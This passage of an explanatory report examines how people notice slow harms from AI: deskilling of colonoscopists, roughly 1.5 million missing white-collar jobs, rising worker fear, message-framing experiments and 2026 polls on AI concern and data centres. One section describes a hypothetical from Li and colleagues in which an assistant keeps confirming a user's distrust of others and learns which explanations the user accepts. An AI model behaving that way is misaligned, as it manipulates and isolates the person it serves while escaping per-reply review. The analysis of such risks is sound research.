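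On average, each of those doctors performed about 42 colonoscopies without AI in the first three months and 34 in the next three. At those rates, one doctor would need almost five years to perform the first 820 and another six years for the second 820. By then the doctor's patients, equipment and experience would all have changed.

Over three months, the loss is very small. At the old detection rate, a doctor would have found adenomas in about 10 of the 34 later patients, but the Polish doctors averaged just under 8. A doctor could easily put that drop down to luck. With so few patients, the difference between a doctor's earlier and later rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, which is larger than the six-point fall itself. About 27% of doctors whose true rate had dropped by six points would see their recorded rate go up.

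Individual results varied widely in the Norwegian records. One experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5% after using AI, while another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%. The first doctor's drop was larger than the Polish average, and each period included more than 200 procedures. Even so, a simple test suggests that a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

These calculations assume that the doctor keeps an accurate count. A doctor relying on memory has even less information, because a missed adenoma looks like a healthy bowel, and if cancer develops years later, another doctor may find it. In the card-deck experiments, people who drew too few cards could miss a rare loss, but they saw the loss if they drew it. A doctor can miss many adenomas without ever learning of them, so more experience doesn't solve the problem.

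A hospital that combines its doctors' records can detect a fall in their skills much sooner. It would then have to alarm the doctors with a statistic that may contradict their impression that every procedure went normally.

### Jobs that never opened

The evidence on office jobs also depends on a comparison that nobody can see directly. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI. The report found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while employment in the rest of the economy grew by 4.4 million.

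RAISE US has a stake in the subject. Its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and it has more than $500 million to spend on education and training (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

To calculate such a gap, researchers estimate how fast employment grew before the pandemic, extend that growth to the present and subtract the actual number of jobs. If employment was E at the end of 2019 and had been growing at a rate g, the expected number t years later is:

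E × (1 + g)^t

Small differences in g matter because they add up over several years. Suppose an industry had 30 million jobs at the end of 2019. After seven years, it would have 34.2 million jobs if it grew 1.9% a year and 33.1 million if it grew 1.4%. If it actually has 32 million, the gap is 2.2 million at the higher rate and 1.1 million at the lower.

Other estimates of the missing jobs are much larger. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, extends the 2015–2019 trend for finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) gives a figure for the same sectors based on hiring from 2010 to 2019.

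| Estimate | Years used for the trend | Missing jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, November 2026 | 2005–2019 | 1.5 million |
| Axios, February 2026 | 2010–2019 | 2.3 million |
| Levanon, early 2026 | 2015–2019 | About 3 million |

The longest period includes the 2008 financial crisis, which probably lowers its growth rate and so narrows the gap. The estimates also seem to cover somewhat different jobs. Levanon's figures imply that his sectors employ about 34.5 million people, compared with 31.9 million in the November report. All three estimates show a shortfall, but its size depends heavily on choices that the headline doesn't show.

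According to the November report, the shortfall comes mainly from employers not hiring, rather than from layoffs. Levanon describes a manager who decides not to hire this quarter, then does the same in later quarters. No one is laid off, and no one files for unemployment benefits over a job that was never advertised. RBC, a Canadian bank, likewise found that employers were holding the number of junior positions flat while adding experienced workers, a trend that doesn't appear in statistics on layoffs or benefit claims.

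The change is hard to notice from inside an office. A gap of 1.5 million jobs out of 33.4 million is like a department having 21 employees instead of 22. The gap also grew slowly. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reports that these sectors gained an average of 49,000 jobs a month in the decade before April 2023 and have lost 19,000 a month since. The difference between the two rates is about one job in 500 each month. Employees may get used to each slightly smaller team, as people seem to get used to slightly warmer winters.

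A graduate who sends 100 applications and receives 100 rejections has had a bad experience, and parents and friends will hear about it. But a rejection doesn't show whether the employer hired somebody else, cancelled the post or gave the work to an AI system. Irwin and Brown report that in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was only 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026. If the total number of advertisements stayed the same, a graduate who would have seen 100 entry-level openings would see 92 to 97.

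### Is AI the cause?

The gap is a measure of how far white-collar employment has departed from its old trend, and it doesn't identify the cause. According to the November report, higher interest rates and the reversal of heavy pandemic hiring may explain part of it. AI is also unlikely to be the whole cause because employment in these sectors peaked in late 2022 or early 2023, before businesses used AI widely.

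Levanon thinks pandemic hiring cannot explain most of the gap. The information sector, which includes many technology firms, accounts for less than a tenth of his 3 million missing jobs. Banking, consulting and administrative support all fell short by similar proportions, and the gap was still widening in early 2026, when a temporary correction should have been ending. Output in these sectors kept growing. This is good evidence of a lasting change, but AI is only one possible cause. Employers who cut back in 2023 may have found they could manage with fewer people.

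Expectations make the question harder. Axios suggests that some employers may be holding back on hiring because they expect AI to save labour soon. Kulveit and colleagues similarly predict that firms and workers will invest less in human skills once they expect AI to replace them. These expectations could therefore reduce hiring before AI can do the work.

Researchers can test AI's role more directly by comparing workers who are more and less exposed to it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) did this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, using records from the largest American payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, even after the researchers accounted for changes affecting whole firms. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces work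 rather than helping people do it, as one would expect if AI were responsible.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that early employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates whose subjects were most exposed to AI. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same when they counted people who wanted a job but had stopped looking.

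These findings may be compatible. An accounting graduate who takes a café job is employed, so she lowers average earnings without raising unemployment. Harm to the most exposed graduates could also be too small to see in an average for all graduates. The evidence that AI has reduced some young people's prospects is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused most of the 1.5 million missing jobs.

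### Fear without a single shock

Layoffs have been unusually rare, so workers should have stayed fairly calm if people needed a striking event to become afraid. Brown and Rothschild reported in *Concern about finding a job is spiking* (October 2026) that weekly claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for a month, which had seldom happened since the 1960s.

Yet workers' fear has risen quickly. In August 2026, 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year, as Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* for the polling company Gallup. The figure was 13% in 2017, according to Sputnik's *民调：超四分之一美国人担心因科技发展而失去工作* (2026), a summary in Chinese by a Russian state news agency. The previous seven-point rise, from 13% to 20%, had therefore taken eight years. Slightly fewer workers,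 24%, worried about being laid off.

No single disaster explains the increase, so fear of a slow harm can evidently grow without one. But this doesn't mean that statistics frightened people. Hardly any workers can have calculated an employment trend, and many may have heard warnings from business leaders or news of layoffs at particular firms. Some will have watched an AI system finish in a minute a task that used to take them all morning, which is a vivid personal experience of the possible cause, even for someone who has not yet been harmed.

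Weak hiring may also have played a part. Brown and Rothschild describe Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans very concerned that people who want work can't find it rose from 27% in July 2022 to 48% in October 2026. In a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey, people put their chance of finding another job within three months of losing theirs at only 46%. People with secure jobs seem to have realised that new ones were hard to find, perhaps from friends and relatives who were looking.

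The rise in fear partly supports Jedlička's view that people will react to AI before its worst effects arrive. But Gallup's question measures stated concern, which may not lead anyone to join a union, retrain or vote differently. The question is also about technology in general and the worker's own job, so workers who report worry may not fear the wider loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

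The fear rose among workers both with and without college degrees, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the same poll. Age made a larger difference. In Sputnik's summary, the figure was 34% for people aged 18 to 44 and 19% for those 45 and over. This fits the evidence that AI has mainly affected people at the start of their careers, but younger workers would have reason to worry more anyway. A 25-year-old has about 40 years in which a job could become obsolete, while a 60-year-old may have only five.

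## Public alarm about AI: message experiments and the polls of 2026

American workers have become more afraid of losing their jobs to technology, although no single disaster has frightened them. Yet the AI researchers Li, Jiang and Liu argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026) that slow harms still get too little attention, because people find sudden catastrophes easier to imagine.

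In experiments, people have rated AI's present harms as more likely than an existential catastrophe (one that threatens humanity's survival), and reading about such a catastrophe did little to change their ratings. Polls show that most Americans are concerned about AI but rank it well below prices and health care. It is much harder to tell from these answers how strongly people feel.

### Why slow AI harms might escape notice

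Li and colleagues imagine someone who repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who read only one would find nothing wrong with it. But over many sessions the assistant may keep confirming the same view and learn which explanations the person accepts, until the person struggles to consider any other. Li and colleagues don't claim that AI assistants generally have this effect.

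They give three reasons why people might overlook such harms. First, a gradual loss of independent judgment gives people no event to picture, unlike a catastrophe. Second, the cause is hard to establish. If someone becomes isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Third, researchers have to decide which outcome to measure, for how long and against what baseline, and an average may hide serious harm to a few people.

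Li and colleagues call the resulting underestimation "trajectory neglect". Much of their argument is about how organisations test AI systems. A company that checks replies one at a time can't conclude that its assistant is safe to use every day for a year. This point is sound and would hold even if the public were terrified of slow harms.

They separately argue, but don't test, a claim about public attention. Like Weber, they expect people to pay too little attention to slow harms, but they add that vivid catastrophes attract the attention instead. If they are right, the thought of an AI catastrophe should alarm people more than harms that are already building up do. Warnings of catastrophe might also make people care less about those harms.

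### Do warnings of extinction distract people?

Critics have long argued that such warnings draw attention away from problems like biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

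One group in each experiment read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style similar across groups.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. *Capability* meant how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it, *likelihood* meant the chance of the outcome within ten years, and *impact* meant how significant the outcome would be. In the June experiment, which included all three measures, people rated existential risks well below immediate risks for capability and likelihood, but about the same for impact.

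The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings:

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
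| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks, capability | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks, impact | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low p-value means that chance alone would seldom produce a change this large. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if the headlines had no effect, about three of 69 tests would look significant at the usual 5% level, so the researchers adjusted the p-values upwards to account for the number of tests.

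The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the impact rating in May, which narrowly missed significance. The same rating rose slightly in June, with an unadjusted p-value of 0.45. That implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.18 to +0.40, so a fall of more than a fifth of a point is unlikely. The two experiments differed in design and sample. Half of the May participants were British, and each person in May rated one statement of each kind, whereas the June participants rated them all. Even so, the results count against any large distraction effect. In February, warnings of catastrophe raised ratings of immediate risks, and the pandemic studies found little sign that a new threat drained a finite pool of worry.

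These three questions measured people's judgments, not their feelings. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a press release about the experiments, describes people as more worried about present risks. But someone can be sure that AI will make biased decisions without feeling any alarm about it. The impact ratings are also hard to interpret. A threat to humanity's survival is worse than biased hiring, yet people gave the two similar scores. They may have rated everything serious near the top of the scale, which would leave no room to show that extinction is worse.

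Warnings of extinction could also affect institutions without changing public opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but points out that they leave open how such warnings influence funding, expertise and regulators' attention. A government with a fixed budget for AI safety has to choose which risks to spend it on, even if ministers and voters worry about all of them. The experiments also tested the effect of reading five headlines once, which may be smaller than the effect of years of news coverage.

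### Messages about jobs, children and extinction

A test by campaigners comes closer to measuring what might make people act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that advocates should mobilise the public against AI's everyday harms first and use that pressure to win rules that also reduce catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which ran the research. They take extinction risk seriously and had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail, but the result supports the strategy they recommend.

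In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative.

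Each person saw each message an average of 3.3 times (60/18), and the whole sample made nearly 16,000 pairs of choices. A simple way to score a message is to subtract how often people picked it as worst from how often they picked it as best. A message picked as best in 35% of its appearances and as worst in 20% would score 15 points. A score of zero means people picked it as best and worst equally often.

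Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Messages about children also did well, and more consistently than any other theme. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. The paper's summary overstates this by calling existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics". It was worst or second-worst in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

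With only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can make a whole theme look weak. For example, people disliked a message about an AI therapist that made the speaker doubt what was real, and without it the mental health theme would have scored about zero. Better messages about extinction might also have raised that theme's score.

The scores are relative, so they don't show how many people any message would move. Jobs could have ranked first even if nobody intended to sign anything. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position, so a worker might feel real urgency and enrol in an evening course without ever contacting a politician.

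Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations for the weak response to extinction: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge inferring these explanations from research on other subjects, and the message test can't distinguish between them. Simpler explanations would fit equally well. People may think extinction unlikely, or doubt that signing a petition could prevent it.

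Search data suggest that individual cases attract attention. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after prominent warnings from scientists. Searches about AI and suicide jumped after news reports about deaths that people linked to chatbots, including those of two American teenagers. In August 2025, searches for "AI regulation" rose along with them. But searches measure attention rather than worry, and the researchers warn that search patterns are volatile and don't reliably predict lasting public pressure.

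### Vividness and speed are different things

Trippenbach and colleagues call the danger of an AI takeover abstract, because nobody has experienced anything like it. They are thinking of events such as a superintelligent AI outcompeting humanity. Li and colleagues think catastrophes are easy to picture, but they have somewhat different ones in mind. They mention nuclear war and pandemics, for which people already have images and memories.

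Trippenbach and colleagues explain the influence of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, in a similar way. Viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and many remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also did better than those about existential risk in the foundation's test, which fits this explanation. The researchers suggest another reason, that worries about global security had probably raised the scores for weapons.

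Neither the Zurich experiments nor the message test can show whether a harm's slowness makes people calm. Both compared present harms with future ones, or one subject with another, and a present harm can be vivid or statistical. A gradual harm can also be easy to picture:

| | Easy to picture | Known mainly through statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A firm dismisses a named clerk on the day it installs an AI system | The yearly chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack rises from 1% to 2% |
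| Gradual | An illustrator loses her clients one by one | The country has 1.5 million fewer office jobs than earlier trends implied |

A message about "jobs" could describe three of these four cases. If Weber is right, people should worry least about gradual harms that they know mainly through statistics. Inequality usually grows slowly and people often learn of it from figures, so its weak scores fit this prediction. But jobs came top even though AI may also be affecting employment slowly, and existential risk came last even though many people probably imagine it as sudden.

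A better experiment would keep the harm the same and vary how fast it happens and how vividly it is described. All participants would read that AI had eliminated 1,200 office jobs in a town, but half would read that this took one week and half that it took six years. Within each half, some would also read about a clerk who had lost her job, and the rest would see only the total. Researchers could then estimate the effects of speed and vividness separately. They would need to ask how worried people felt as well as how likely they thought further losses were.

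### High concern in the autumn of 2026

Opinion polls show widespread concern about AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned). More people worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%).

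Most people (86%) also supported independent safety standards, even if the standards slowed development. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports similar views from a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. In late September, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% thought too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said "too quickly", as did 54% of Republicans.

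Concern also appears to be growing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a rapid rise and says that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call the risks of AI very serious. Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that young adults in particular have become more wary and fear that AI will take jobs.

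Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys for the research publication Our World in Data. He left out polls that let anyone sign up, because their samples can be badly unrepresentative. All five surveys found more negative than positive views of AI, but the gap varied greatly with the question. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned, almost six to one. Quinnipiac's March survey asked whether AI would do more harm or good in people's daily lives, and 55% said harm and 34% said good, or 1.6 to one. One likely reason for the difference is that Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, and Quinnipiac did not.

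Pew's results are also the best evidence of a long-term rise in concern. In 2021, the ratio of concerned to excited people was only about two to one. Pew worded the question slightly differently then, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs", but this seems unlikely to explain the whole change. The trend is less clear over shorter periods. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good was 53% in September, slightly lower than in March.

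The high level of concern about human survival can be consistent with the experiments, in which people rated existential risks as relatively unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi asked about likelihood in 2024, whereas Quinnipiac asked about concern in 2026, after new warnings about out-of-control AI agents. People can also be very concerned about something they think improbable, as the electric-shock study suggests.

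These polls are good evidence that people aren't indifferent to AI, but they show little about how people view slow harms in particular, because most of the questions are about AI in general. Someone concerned about "human survival" may be imagining an engineered disease, an attack by machines or a gradual loss of control over society.

### Lower priority

People who worry about AI may still care more about other problems. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. The survey came more than a year before the autumn 2026 polls, so opinion may have changed since.

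*Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Gracia and Shepard, 2026) reports an April 2026 Pew survey that asked 5,103 adults whether each of 13 national problems was "very big". AI was not on the list, so the survey can't show where the public would have ranked it. Unemployment, the item closest to the fear that AI will take jobs, tied for last place at 36%, though that was up 11 points from early 2025. The share was 44% among people under 30 and 29% among those 65 and over.

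Polls taken before the November 2026 midterm elections give more recent evidence. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports AP-NORC and Gallup surveys that both covered a subject connected with AI. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran came first in Gallup's survey. The Economist/YouGov (2026) instead asked 1,403 registered voters to name the country's most important problem in their own words.

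| Survey | Question | Leading answers | Where AI stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic Foundation, June 2025 | Importance of various problems | War, climate change and others ranked above AI | Low on the list |
| Pew, April 2026 | Is this a very big national problem? | Money in politics 74%, health care costs 73% | Not on the list |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | Most important issues in your vote | Economy 85%, cost of living 84% | 35% |
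| Gallup, October 2026 | Is this extremely important to your vote? | Economy, health care, Iran | 30% for building data centres |
| The Economist/YouGov, October 2026 | Most important problem, in your own words | Inflation 22%, presidential leadership 14% | No category of its own |

In the clearest of these results, AP-NORC found that about a third of adults counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, a substantial share but less than half the share for the economy. The Economist/YouGov question is a much stricter test, because each person's answer counts towards only one category. Only 1% named the environment, although 44% of Americans had told Gallup in March that they worried a great deal about climate change. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that on election day about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state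 of democracy, which left only about three in ten for all other issues combined.

Weber's account offers one explanation for why people are highly concerned about AI but give it lower priority. They may sincerely tell pollsters that AI worries them yet feel little urgency, because most of the harm is still remote from their lives. Rising prices, by contrast, affect them every week. Khatib (2026), in *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices*, notes that gasoline prices rose 9.1% in September alone.

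But people could give the same answers even if they felt strongly about AI. Some may count it as part of another issue. A woman who fears that AI will take her job might choose "the economy", and Trippenbach and colleagues think the public sees AI mainly as part of a wider set of economic and social pressures. Fear of AI may also be hard to turn into a vote, because voters who see no difference between the parties on AI have no reason to let it decide their choice, however frightened they are. In Labow's report, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job of handling AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans.

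Poll results also depend on the alternatives in the question. When AP-NORC asked only about the government's approach to AI, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that when AP-NORC asked registered voters about priorities for the next Congress, about eight in ten chose lowering the cost of living and seven in ten chose ending the Iran war. The first result alone might suggest that AI was one of the public's most urgent concerns.

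### The data centre down the road

People can also see AI locally in data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run it. In a Quinnipiac University poll reported by EconoTimes, 72% opposed building an AI data centre in their own community and 21% supported it. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, said that AI faces a test of public acceptance "when it acquires a physical address".

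One might expect this if people react more strongly to things they can see. A proposed data centre has a location, a size and a planned start date. Residents can imagine it at the end of their road without any statistics, so it should feel psychologically closer than a slow change in the job market.

But people may oppose a data centre for reasons other than fear of AI. Residents may expect higher electricity bills, noise or heavy water use, and might also object to a warehouse of the same size. EconoTimes reports that the US Energy Information Administration links growing electricity use partly to data centres. People may also distrust the companies involved. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Others may find it easier to take sides on a building than on the slow loss of office jobs, because a council can refuse permission for the building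 but has no way to stop the job losses.

The share of people who opposed a local data centre (72%) was almost the same as the share concerned about human survival (73%), so the figures don't show that the visible object caused more alarm. The questions are too different to compare directly, but if visibility matters, it may affect how strongly people feel or what they do. Gallup's figure suggests that even this effect is limited, since only 30% of registered voters called data-centre construction extremely important to their vote. Many respondents may have had no data centre planned nearby, or may have seen it as a matter for local government.

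Pollsters could separate some of these explanations by asking one randomly chosen group about an AI data centre, another about an ordinary data centre and a third about a warehouse, all with the same size, noise and demand for electricity. If people opposed all three equally, AI would explain little of the opposition. If they opposed the AI data centre more, their views of AI or its makers would probably be part of the reason. To test the effect of visibility, researchers could survey people before and after they learn of a real proposal near their homes, to see whether they become more worried about AI's other effects or only about the building.

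### What a poll answer can reveal about feeling

Polls can measure how many people express concern when asked, and whether that number changes. People who give stronger answers are probably more likely to feel real fear, but there are fewer of them. Quinnipiac's 73% falls to 38% when only people who were "very concerned" are counted, and in an Ipsos survey that Roser includes, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society. Even "very concerned" may express a considered opinion that the government should act, rather than fear.

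Asking the question also brings the danger to mind, as in the pandemic surveys about climate change, so the answers don't show how often people worry about AI. Behaviour would be stronger evidence, and Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their measures. Pollsters could go further by giving people a small payment and letting them donate some of it to a group that works on AI safety or retrains workers. They could also follow people for a year to see whether those who said they were very concerned changed jobs, joined a union or went to a planning meeting.

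Inaction would still be hard to interpret. A family that fears floods can buy a pump, but a person who fears a gradual loss of human influence has no obvious equivalent. She may do nothing because she feels calm, or because she can't think of anything that would help. A fair test of urgency would therefore have to offer people an action they believed would help.
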